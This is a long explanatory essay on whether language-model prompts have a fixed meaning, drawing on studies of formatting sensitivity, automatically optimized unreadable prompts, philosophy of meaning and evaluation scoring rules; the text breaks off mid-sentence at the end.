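# Do prompts have a fixed meaning? The evidence from formatting sensitivity and unreadable optimized prompts

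## What a prompt is to a language model, and what a fixed meaning would be

A prompt is the input to a language model, a computer program that produces text. The output is the model's response to the prompt or its continuation of it. Most prompts are ordinary sentences, so people tend to assume that a prompt works because of what its words mean. Two kinds of experiment cast doubt on that assumption. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had the model LLaMA-2-7B sort short passages by type of stereotype. Its accuracy rose from 4.3% to 82.6% when they replaced the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" with spaces. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used automatic search to find the string "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which makes the model Vicuna-7B write about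 star formation.

Some people conclude from results like these that a prompt has no meaning of its own and gets one only from the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The strength of this argument depends on what "meaning" and "fixed" mean, since both words have several senses.

### From text to a distribution over outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and symbols from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A program first splits the prompt into tokens. A common word such as "answer" is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word is split into several. The tokens also differ between "answer", "Answer" and "ANSWER", although any reader sees the same word. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA-2-7B), and the rest of the computation is arithmetic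 on these vectors. The numbers in the table and the other numbers that training sets for this arithmetic are the model's weights, which don't change when people use the model.

Because the model computes with vectors rather than spelling, engineers can also skip the text and train the input vectors directly. The trained vectors are called a continuous prompt, or soft prompt, and need not correspond to any tokens.

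This process does not separate layout from content. A person sees a colon or a line break as formatting around the words, but the model receives it in the same sequence as the words. According to Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a library of small edits for testing models, harmless-looking edits that alter answers have in common that they change the token sequence while the text stays the same to a human reader. This explains how formatting could affect an output. It is still surprising that formatting matters much, because a model could in principle map many different token sequences to nearly the same output.

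What the model computes from the prompt is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a special stop token comes up. *Prεεmpt* (2025) turns this into a compact definition. The model is a deterministic algorithm from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, and the response is a random variable that comes from drawing on those distributions one after another. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole output d, made of the tokens a₁ to aₘ, given the prompt p:

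P(d | p) = P(a₁ | p) × P(a₂ | p, a₁) × … × P(aₘ | p, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

A prompt's effect is therefore a probability distribution over outputs, P(output | prompt), and any single response is one draw from it. Two different responses to the same prompt do not show that its effect has changed. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can compute these probabilities exactly, but they often cannot do so with commercial models. For example, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* lists the settings that return token probabilities as unsupported, so an outsider has to estimate the distribution by collecting many responses.

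A base model has learned only to continue text. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), an early essay on how to write for models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, describes the output as a distribution over the ways any person might continue the prompt, including ways the prompt's writer never had in mind. If someone gives a base model a French sentence, hoping for an English translation, the model may well continue with another French sentence, since plenty of French text does that. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests, so the likely continuation of a request is an attempt to carry it out. The colon example comes from a base model, and the star-formation string comes from an instruction-tuned one.

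People often steer a model, especially a base model, by putting worked examples in the prompt. Sclar and colleagues built their prompts from an instruction, one or more solved items in the chosen format, and a new item in the same format with the answer left blank. The model has to continue the pattern. The colons in that experiment were part of a pattern the prompt had already shown, so they were less incidental than a colon in a letter would be.

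### Three kinds of meaning

The conventional meaning of a prompt is what its words mean by the conventions of its language. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such conventions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes in *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*. He treats a language as a function from sentences to meanings, and a community speaks that language when its members follow the function as a convention. Driving on the right is a convention in the same sense, because driving on the left would work as well but everyone benefits when all drivers use the same side. On this account, an English sentence has its conventional meaning whether or not a language model ever processes it.

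The intended meaning is what the writer of the prompt wants the model to do. It usually agrees with the conventional meaning, but *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, gives an example where the two differ. A programmer who writes "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" may want the model to change the code, but the model may follow the conventional meaning and only suggest changes.

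A prompt's functional meaning is the distribution P(output | prompt) that it produces in a given model. The idea comes from *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023), which represents a text's meaning for a model as the distribution of its possible continuations. Two prompts that produce the same distribution in a given model have the same functional meaning in it. The continuations have to be whole stretches of text because the next token alone does little to distinguish prompts. For example, "The" is a likely first word after many different prompts.

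Whether this counts as meaning is disputed. Liu and colleagues connect their definition to Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. They contrast it with the view of the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents that lie outside the language. Functional meaning also resembles meaning in dynamic semantics, an approach in linguistics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* surveys. In dynamic semantics, the meaning of a sentence is roughly an instruction for updating the state of a conversation. The language determines that update, whereas functional meaning is defined in terms of a particular model.

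A stronger view is that the meaning arises on the model's side. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (2025) applies the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs. The prompt is a sign, the model is its interpreter, and the model's processing and output are the "interpretant", Peirce's word for a sign's effect on its interpreter. Adopting this vocabulary means assuming that the model contributes to the meaning. Experiments on colons therefore can't support or undermine the view, and the view is of little help in judging whether those experiments show anything.

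To compare two functional meanings one needs a measure of distance between distributions. Melamed and colleagues use the KL divergence. Let p\* be the original prompt and p the candidate. Draw many outputs d from the model under p\*, and average how much more probable each of them is under p\* than under p, on a logarithmic scale:

KL(p\* ‖ p) = average over d of [log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It can detect changes in probability that a score misses. If a model must answer yes or no, an edit that moves the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% flips its preferred answer, yet the KL divergence (in natural logarithms) is only 0.0008. An edit that moves the probability from 99% to 60% doesn't change the preferred answer, but the KL divergence is 0.46. Most work on formatting reports scores,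 while the work on unreadable strings reports KL divergences, so the two bodies of evidence measure somewhat different things.

A typo can change a prompt's functional meaning without changing the other two kinds of meaning. One of the questions in Tran is "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", and a model that had ranked "wind" highest among the possible answers switched to "snow" when the question began "Which off the following". The intended meaning is still clear. A second model, acting as judge, rated the two versions equivalent, and hardly anyone would disagree. The functional meaning changed at least enough to reorder the answers, though for the reason just given, we can't tell from a flip how large the change was.

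Conventional meaning is hard to assign to a prompt with a typo. Strictly, "which off the following" is not English and has no conventional meaning as a whole, so a reader works out what was meant from the nearest sentence that does have one. The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, starts from similar slips, such as "We're all cremated equal", which listeners understand at once as the speaker intended. He distinguishes a listener's prior theory, which is how the listener is prepared to interpret a speaker beforehand, from the passing theory, which is how the listener actually interprets the words on that occasion. Understanding requires the speaker and listener to agree on the passing theory, and the conventions they learned beforehand don't guarantee that they will. Davidson concluded that literal meaning can differ from conventional meaning. Green (2001), in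 *Davidson's derangement*, replies that malapropisms don't require this conclusion, because the old distinction between what words mean and what speakers mean by them already covers such cases.

Green's account is more convenient for prompts. On that account, "off" keeps its dictionary sense, the sentence is faulty, and whatever the reader recovers counts as intended meaning. But Davidson's point still matters for what follows, because it concerns people. If listeners rely partly on guesswork in ordinary conversation, then the interpreter's contribution is not unique to language models. Anyone who infers from a typo that prompts have no meaning should then say the same about much of what people say to each other.

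The star-formation string is the reverse of the typo. As a whole it has no conventional meaning, but its functional meaning in Vicuna-7B is close to that of a readable request. It can even have an intended meaning. Davidson accepts that people can use a word in a new sense if they have reason to expect their audience to take it that way. Humpty Dumpty fails to mean "a knockdown argument" when he says "glory" to Alice because she has no clue that he is using the word in that sense. Someone who types the string into Vicuna-7B, knowing what it does there, has good reason to expect the result.

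### What "fixed" could require

In one sense every prompt has a fixed functional meaning, because the same weights, tokens and arithmetic always produce the same distribution over next tokens. Anyone who denies that prompts have a fixed meaning must therefore mean that a prompt's effect varies when something else changes, which could be any of several things.

A prompt's meaning could be fixed in the sense that it stays the same when the format changes. This can't require identical output distributions, because a model told to copy out its prompt should produce different text for different spacing. Anthropic also advises writers to match the style of the prompt to the style they want back, since a prompt without markdown (a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type) can lead to a response with less of it. That may be a sensible way to treat formatting. It is fairer to require that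 format variants set the model the same task and get the same answer where the task has one right answer. The variants in the colon example don't meet even this requirement.

A prompt's meaning could be fixed across models. A stronger model will answer questions that a weaker one gets wrong, so the same prompt will have different functional meanings in the two, even though no one would want to say that it means different things. Having the same meaning across models therefore has to mean that the models attempt the same task, whether or not they succeed. This is harder to measure than accuracy, and a researcher usually has to rely on a human or automatic judge to decide whether a response addresses the request.

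The change could also be from one version of a model to another. The advice companies give developers suggests that they face this constantly. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that prompts tuned for other models might not work immediately with GPT-4.1, because it followed instructions more closely and inferred less. For GPT-5.5, the company recommended starting again from the smallest prompt that does the job, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. According to Anthropic's guide, emphatic orders to use a tool, which developers wrote because older models used their tools too seldom, can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too often.

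All this is advice from vendors and includes no measurements. Some of it is also compatible with prompts having a fixed meaning. OpenAI tells developers who move to GPT-6.2 to revisit instructions like "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger model of that family, is already more concise by default. "Be concise" means "write less" without specifying how much. If the default length changes, the same instruction produces a different result even though its conventional meaning is the same, much as "turn it down a little" does on a quieter radio.

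Even a single version of a hosted model can behave differently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which compared one hosted model in June and in August, warns that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because users reach the weights through the company's serving software, which they cannot hold constant. Experiments on open models that researchers run themselves are therefore better controlled, even when the models are old. In a hosted model, a prompt's effect depends on the serving software as well as the weights.

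### The argument

The case against a fixed meaning runs as follows.

1. If conventional meaning fixed what a prompt does, then prompts with the same conventional meaning would have the same effect.
2. Format variants have the same conventional meaning, and they do not have the same effect.
3. If conventional meaning fixed what a prompt does, then strings with no conventional meaning would have no reliable effect.
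4. Some strings with no conventional meaning do have a reliable effect.
5. So something other than the language fixes the effect of a prompt, and that something is the weights.

The formatting evidence (premises 1 and 2) and the evidence from unreadable strings (premises 3 and 4) would each be enough on its own to show that a prompt's conventional meaning does not determine its effect, so a critic has to find a fault in both.

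Premise 1 needs a threshold, since no two prompts have exactly the same effect. It also assumes that the model is a competent reader. If a student with shaky English solves an exam question in one wording and fails it in another, nobody would conclude that the question had no meaning. A model that fails because of a colon may be in the same position. The formatting evidence can show that a prompt's conventional meaning is not enough to determine its functional meaning. But no fact about a model could show that the prompt lacks a conventional meaning, because conventional meaning depends on what a community of speakers does.

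Premise 2 looks safest in its claim about meaning. Sclar and colleagues defined equivalent formats with a hand-written grammar that keeps the field names and their arrangement fixed and varies only the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. Few people would say that these changes alter the request. The doubtful part is "the same effect", which experimenters mostly measure as accuracy under a scoring rule that determines whether an output counts as correct. If the rule is strict about the form of an answer, measured accuracy could change a lot even when the model's grasp of the question had hardly changed.

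The problem with premise 3 is that it treats meaning as all or nothing. "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" is not a sentence in any language, but it contains "of stars", which would help a person guess the subject. If the recognizable fragments are what make the prompt work, the string is closer to very bad English than to noise. Premise 4 depends on what "reliable" means. It could mean reliable over repeated runs of the model used in the search, or reliable across many models, which is much harder to achieve.

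The argument depends most on its last step, which has the least support. If conventional meaning does not fix a prompt's effect, it does not follow that the weights alone do. The weights play a causal part in the effect of every prompt, including the clearest English request, so it is true but uninteresting that they play a part here. Training fitted the weights to an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it by people following the conventions of their languages, so "the language or the weights" may be a false choice. *Imprompt* (2026), a formal language for writing programs out of prompts, treats the prompt history as inducing a distribution, which may suggest that the weights give effect to a prompt as an interpreter does to a program. That comparison leaves out how those conventions shaped the weights.

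### What each hypothesis predicts

To make the question one that evidence can settle, each side needs a version that could turn out wrong.

Under the *language hypothesis*, a prompt's conventional meaning fixes its functional meaning, except when the model misreads it. Under the *weights hypothesis*, a prompt's effect depends on the particular model's peculiarities, so its conventional meaning predicts the effect poorly and one has to try the prompt on that model to find out what it does.

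Between them lies what one can call the *training-text hypothesis*. It generalizes an idea from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), a mathematical study of why examples in a prompt help. In that study each training document comes from a hidden "concept", θ, which governs what text is likely. The model never sees the concept and has to infer it from the prompt:

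P(output | prompt) = sum over θ of P(output | prompt, θ) × P(θ | prompt)

On this account, a prompt is evidence about what sort of document it belongs to. Its conventional meaning is usually excellent evidence, but so are other features, and some prompts are misleading. A row of unrelated examples is already unlikely to appear in training text, and the study notes that the choice of delimiter can add to the mismatch. The mathematics concerns artificial text from a simple statistical process (a hidden Markov model), so it applies to real models only by analogy. But it shows how a colon could affect a model's output for a reason other than its conventional meaning or a quirk of one model's weights. A garbled string could work the same way if its pieces are good evidence for a topic.

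| | Language hypothesis | Training-text hypothesis | Weights hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format variants | Small differences, which shrink as models become better readers | Larger differences where a format is rare in training text; models with similar training text favour the same formats | Differences of any size; models disagree about which formats are good |
| Unreadable strings | No reliable effect, except through readable remnants | Reliable effect when the pieces tend to occur near the topic in training text | Reliable effect even from pieces with no link to the topic |
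| Transfer to another model | Readable prompts transfer and unreadable ones do not | Unreadable prompts transfer in part, and better between models with similar training text and tokens | Unreadable prompts transfer only between close relatives, such as two tunings of one base model |
| Single tokens | A token matters as its word matters to the sentence; nonsense tokens can go without loss | A token matters through its associations, and grammar counts for less | Nothing outside the model shows which tokens matter |

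Large differences between format variants would count against the language hypothesis but would not show which of its two rivals is right. Deciding between them requires checking whether different models do well and badly with the same formats. If a format that sharply lowers one model's score also sharply lowers another's, the cause is probably something the models share, and the obvious candidate is their training text.

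The best way to separate the hypotheses is to test whether a prompt that works on one model also works on another. If an unreadable string transfers, that is evidence against the language hypothesis, because the string has no conventional meaning, and against the weights hypothesis, because the second model has different weights. Separately trained models might have similar weights, or at least similar behavior, because they learned from similar text, but that explanation supports the training-text hypothesis. Ordinary prompts are already some evidence against the pure form of the weights hypothesis, since "Describe the star formation process" works on practically every instruction-tuned model.

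Transfer between models does not have to follow conventional meaning, though. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) study "subliminal cues". These are choices of content or wording that neither tell the model which answer to give nor offer evidence about the question, such as which of several paraphrases appears in an irrelevant story. If such cues pushed different models the same way, the models would share something beyond the conventional meanings of words.

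For single tokens, Boix-Adsera and Tessler supply a useful way to put the question. Take a prompt with several slots, and let ℓ be the logarithm of the odds of one answer against another. Their model of the effect is a plain sum, with one contribution βᵢ for whatever text sᵢ fills slot i:

ℓ(s) = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + βₙ(sₙ)

A sentence's conventional meaning is built systematically from its words and structure. If the effect of an unreadable prompt is close to the sum of the effects of its pieces, then those pieces also contribute consistently to the whole, regardless of their dictionary meanings. If the sum fits badly, the effect depends on the particular combination, and removing one odd-looking fragment may destroy it. An experimenter can test this by deleting or replacing the tokens one at a time and measuring how much the KL divergence changes.

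## How far scores move when only the formatting changes

The colon example is one of thousands of comparisons that Sclar and colleagues made with FormatSpread, a tool that searches for a prompt's best and worst formats. All the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But later studies of prompt sensitivity still build on this one, and its definitions show what a claim about "mere formatting" involves.

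### Which formats count as equivalent

In Sclar and colleagues' grammar, a prompt consists of fields, such as a passage and an answer. Each field has a name (the "descriptor"), a separator and a slot for the text.

| Part of the format | What may vary | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Field name | Capitalization only | passage, Passage, PASSAGE |
| Separator after the name | Punctuation or white space | colon, double colon, dash, tab, line break |
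| Space between fields | Punctuation or white space | comma, line break, semicolon and line break |
| Numbering of items | Style of the number | 1, A, a, i, I |
| Wrapper around the number | Brackets or a full stop | (A), A., [A] |

Formats that differ only in these ways count as equivalent. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the solved examples and any mention of "A or B" in the instruction change to match. The grammar also excludes some combinations nobody would write, such as a line break inside each field but a space between the fields.

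The next step is to score a model on one set of test items, D, under each format from p₁ to pₙ. With m for the score, the spread is

spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D)

If three formats score 48, 62 and 71, the spread is 71 − 48 = 23 points. The spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so one terrible format among many good ones can make it large.

Testing hundreds of formats on every item takes many evaluations, so FormatSpread treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. It starts with a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. In each round it draws one value at random from every distribution, tests the format with the highest value on a small batch of new items and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get most of the testing. Half the evaluations go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst in the same way. With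 320 formats, this method came within one point of the true spread between best and worst using 51,200 evaluations, about a sixth of the number needed to test every format on every item. Dividing the same number evenly among the formats came within four points.

### What they found

Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, using ten randomly chosen formats per task and 1,000 items per format. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning. Sampling twenty formats instead of ten should widen the spread by at least five points in about 17% of tasks.

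Sclar and colleagues ran the search over 320 formats for two models. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56. GPT-3.5 is steadier than this comparison suggests. Because OpenAI did not release all of the model's probabilities, the researchers scored it by whether its text began with the right answer. Under that rule, the open models had median spreads of 12 to 28 points, even with only ten formats.

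The stereotype task shows the same contrast. LLaMA-2-70B scored 84% with its best format and 4% with its worst, almost the same gap that the colons made in the 7B model. GPT-3.5 scored 85% and 80%. The language hypothesis predicts this smaller gap for a model that is better at interpreting text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a similar result from 2024, when He and others compared plain text, markdown and two data formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it, and no format was best for both models.

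Some of the lowest scores are too low to come from random guessing. In the task with the 87.6-point spread, LLaMA-2-70B chose between two options and scored 92% in one format and 4% in another. Guessing would score about 50%, so to score 4% the model must pick the wrong option almost every time, as it would if the format had changed which task it was doing. Another possible cause is the scoring rule. When Sclar and colleagues scored what appears to be the same pair of stereotype formats by generated text, the version with colons scored higher, at 61.2% to 33.2%.

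### How much of this is chance

Scores on 1,000 items vary by chance, and comparing the best and worst of ten formats tends to select the scores that chance moved most. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in every format. If each format were tested on an independent sample of 1,000 items, each score would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. The highest and lowest of ten such scores lie on average 3.1 standard errors apart, so the spread would be about 5 points even if formatting had no effect.

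Sclar and colleagues used the same items for every format, which lowers the spread expected from chance, because only items on which two formats give different results can make their scores differ. If any two formats differ on a fifth of the items, chance alone gives a spread of about 3 points. The median spread of 7.5 points is clearly larger. Removing the noise, by subtracting the squares of the spreads rather than the spreads themselves, leaves roughly 6 or 7 points.

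GPT-3.5's median spread of 6.4 points is weak evidence that formatting matters in the typical task. The highest and lowest of 320 scores tend to lie further apart than the highest and lowest of ten, so on the same assumptions chance alone would produce a spread of about 9 points with independent items and 6 with shared ones. But a quarter of GPT-3.5's tasks had spreads of 14.8 points or more, which chance does not explain.

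Sampling error makes it uncertain whether a gap between two formats would recur on new questions, but the answers that changed on the tested questions still changed. Answers can also change without producing any spread in scores. Suppose a model is tested on two questions with twelve templates, and it gets the first question right only with the first six templates and the second only with the last six. Every template then scores 50%, so the spread is zero.

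To catch this, *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures sensitivity question by question. For each question, it calculates the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. In the example just given, 36 of the 66 pairs disagree, so the score is 0.55. This score is closer to a test of functional meaning than the spread is, but it misses any change in the answer that doesn't make it go from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

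### Whether formats are good or bad in themselves

Changing a prompt's format can reverse which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B leads by at least two points in one format, Sclar and colleagues found a 14.1% chance that the other leads by at least two points in a different format. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, which come from different developers, the chance of a reversal was 14.0%, and both leads were significant in 47% of reversals.

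When one format beats another on one model, it often fails to do so on a second model, which favours the weights hypothesis. If a format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was 56% between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% between Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version. If the training-text hypothesis were right, we would expect more agreement, at least within the LLaMA-2 family.

 

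These percentages may understate the agreement between models. Many pairs of formats have nearly tied scores, so their order is close to random in any model, which pulls the average towards 50%. A fairer test would count only pairs with a large score gap in the first model.

The effect of a single formatting change is just as hard to predict. Removing the space after a double colon raised accuracy on one task from 41.8% to 61.6%, and changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy on another from 61.4% to 71.4%, but neither change helps in general. Across 31 tasks on LLaMA-2-7B, only the choice of separator and the style of numbering had much effect on their own, and even then in fewer than half the tasks.

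Sclar and colleagues also made two single formatting changes in a row and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected from three unrelated scores. If each change added a fixed amount, as in Boix-Adsera and Tessler's sum, the rate should be nearer to half. Noise accounts for part of this, since each score rested on only 250 items, but there is no sign that the effects of a format's parts add up to its overall effect.

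The order of the solved examples can matter too. Sclar and colleagues kept it constant so that it would not affect their results. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Yao Lu and others as showing that the order of the examples often matters more than their number. Reordering leaves every example intact, so it is at least as pure a change of form as a new separator.

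### Explanations for the sensitivity

The simplest explanation is that models are sensitive to formatting where they are unsure of the answer. Zhuo and colleagues found that the more probability a model gave to the correct answer, the less its correctness depended on the template. When two answers are almost equally probable, a small shift can change which one the model picks. A format that makes one label slightly more probable on every question can therefore turn many close answers from right to wrong. This doesn't explain why a colon would shift the probabilities at all.

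Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) found a related pattern in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* Prompts with less stable predictions tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.88. But they varied the text of the test item and not the prompt around it, so their result is more about unstable answers in general than about formatting. Part of the correlation also came from random sampling of the output, since it fell to −0.55 when the model always chose its most probable token.

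Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A language model computes in stages, called layers, and at each layer a vector h represents the prompt so far. They treat the rest of the computation as a function that turns h into the log probability of the next token y. A Taylor expansion approximates such a function near one point by a straight line. For two prompts with vectors h₀ and h₁, it gives

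log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which records how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number of h₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side cannot exceed the length of the gradient times the distance between the vectors:

|∇ log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Liu and Chu measured the distance between models' internal representations of prompts with the same meaning. In eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, they found that this distance mostly grows from layer to layer. In Llama 3.2-3B, it rose from near zero to about 70. If the models drew these prompts together, the distance would shrink and the outputs would have to agree. The gradient did shrink across the layers, but not enough to keep the bound on the difference between outputs low. In an image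 classifier they used for comparison, the middle layers drew pictures of the same class together.

They also replaced the vector of one prompt with the vector of another at a chosen layer and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, without the replacement, the log probability of the correct answer differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, so one prompt made the answer about twelve times as probable as the other did. Replacing the vector a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model cut the difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73.

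The account shows how sensitivity is possible, but a high upper bound does not guarantee a large difference. If the shift between the vectors is at right angles to the gradient, the output barely changes however long the shift is. The straight-line approximation also holds only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The contrast with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one, which caps the distance at 2, and evidently did not do so for the language models. The later one copies in the other prompt's vector, the less computation remains in which the outputs could differ, so the intervention was bound to produce some reduction.

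Distinguishing formats is also useful for a model, since it may have to continue in the same format. Sclar and colleagues could identify which of ten formats a prompt used from LLaMA-2-7B's final vector, with at least 98% accuracy on every task they analysed. This information does no harm unless it interferes with the answer.

One of Liu and Chu's comparisons bears more directly on meaning. In most of the models they tested, typos moved the vectors furthest, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. They attribute this to paraphrases of one to three words leaving most tokens unchanged, while typos disrupt the tokens more.

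### Changes of wording

Studies from 2026 also test changes in wording, some of them on much newer models. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 7.72 points on average. Rearranging the grammar while keeping the words lowered them by 1.64. Stronger models were no less sensitive to wording. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points when words were replaced with synonyms, while Llama 3.2-1B, which was already close to guessing, lost 0.9.

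Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract knowledge of language, but their own example suggests another reading. The answer to a question about Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", which the rewritten version changes to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original is the name of a theory, so a psychology student might hesitate over the rewritten version too. Rewriting also almost always lowers scores, whereas format changes raise them as readily as they lower them. One would expect this if the rewriting removed information, or if the models had seen the original questions in training. On a reading test where the rewriting left the answer string unchanged, most models lost between 3 and 6 points.

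In a larger study, Xie and colleagues had one model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways. A second model responded to all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and a third graded the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades tended to have grades that varied less across versions, and a straight line accounted for 70% of the variation. They call this a scaling law, but grades can't exceed 100, so those that average near the top have little room to vary.

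Several of their rewrites also change the request. Some surround it with irrelevant history or fiction, and others add hedges such as "roughly" or "if applicable". The grader had only the original instruction, so a response could lose marks for following the hedges in the rewritten prompt.

Making prompts more specific, for example by naming the sorting method in a request for code that sorts a list, reduced the variation in grades in all six kinds of task. The more specific prompts have more conventional meaning than the originals and left the model less to decide. A pure weights hypothesis would give no reason to expect the variation to fall.

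*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects earlier results on paraphrase, including a 45-point gap between Llama-2-70B-chat's scores on the best and worst of a set of equivalent prompts. In the Llama-2 family, variation between prompts rose slightly from the 7B model to the 70B model, even though the larger model performed better.

### Medical questions

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 exam questions. Shuffling the answer options made the 4-billion-parameter version change its answer 59.1% of the time on average. In one case it chose B, the correct artery, then chose B again after a shuffle had put a different artery there. Moving every option along by one or two places lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points. Adding three solved examples to the prompt, which usually helps, lowered accuracy from 47.6%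 to 35.7% and made the model favour certain letters more strongly.

MedGemma's accuracy was below 50%, so it could not reliably answer many of these questions, and a model that is guessing may well choose by position. The flip rate therefore reflects both lack of knowledge and sensitivity to order. But the 27-point drop must come partly from questions that it could answer in the original order.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports smaller effects in older models. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. The evidence is thin because it comes from 100 questions and a valid response can still be wrong.

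Other changes alter the information in the prompt. *Green Shielding* (2026) reports that hiding the answer options cut accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, by 22.2%. This drop is not evidence against a fixed meaning, because a question without its options is a different and harder question.

Researchers can also check whether people think a rewrite has changed anything. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, clinicians judged both the original cases and versions with a different tone or gender. Their majority verdict differed between the two versions in roughly 9% to 27% of comparisons, which the researchers excluded before measuring the models. Some of these differences may be ordinary disagreement among clinicians, but expert readers also reached different conclusions after edits that look superficial.

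### Which changes leave the meaning alone

Premise 2 of the argument against fixed meaning is that format variants have the same conventional meaning but different effects. Fewer formatting changes preserve conventional meaning than the studies assume.

The assumption that a formatting change preserves a prompt's meaning is safest for changes to the spacing around a separator, the capitalization of a field name, or the order of solved examples. No convention of English gives "answer" and "Answer" different meanings as field names. Changes to the order of answer options also belong in this group, provided that no option refers to another, as "all of the above" does.

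Separators and numbering are less clear cases. A line break or a colon marks where one field ends and the next begins, and a weaker mark can leave that in doubt. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that some of their separators, such as the double colon, are unusual. At least one of the two formats behind GPT-3.5's widest gap used special Unicode characters for Roman numerals, which few people ever type. None of this changes the request, but under the training-text hypothesis an unusual mark could still affect the output.

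Rewording a prompt often changes its meaning. "Ladder of necessities" does not name Maslow's theory as "hierarchy of needs" does, and one of Alkaeed's substitutions replaces "auscultation", listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. Liu and Chu took twelve templates from Zhuo and colleagues as having the same meaning, but three of them add a request to reply with A, B, C or D, and others differ in whether they end with "Answer:". Liu and Chu measured the probability that the correct letter comes next, and a letter follows "Answer:" much more naturally than it follows a bare list of options. A competent reader would also treat those prompts differently.

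Some large effects remain even among the safest changes, such as the 20 points from deleting a space and the 10 points from changing capitals to lower case. These are selected examples from one small base model. In Sclar and colleagues' wider sample, 11% of single changes moved accuracy by at least five points when they scored answers by probability, and 24% did when they scored generated text. The second half of premise 2 therefore depends partly on the scoring rule. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that in four newer models, differences in accuracy between formats largely tracked whether a program could parse the output.

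## How much of the sensitivity lies in the model and how much in the scoring

A strict scoring rule can record a drop in accuracy when a model gives the same answer in a different form. Some of the evidence for premise 2, that format variants have different effects, may therefore reflect how answers were scored.

### How a rule can mark a correct answer wrong

Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is B, and the prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The model writes "I have chosen option B". The simplest scoring rule marks this reply wrong because it differs from the stored answer, "B". Most programs first try to extract the letter, but a pattern that matches one phrasing will miss another.

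For questions without options, a common rule measures how many words the reply shares with the stored answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give the example of a model that replies "Fifty years" when the stored answer is "50 years". Half the words in the reply appear in the stored answer (the precision), and half the words in the stored answer appear in the reply (the recall). The usual score, F1, combines the two:

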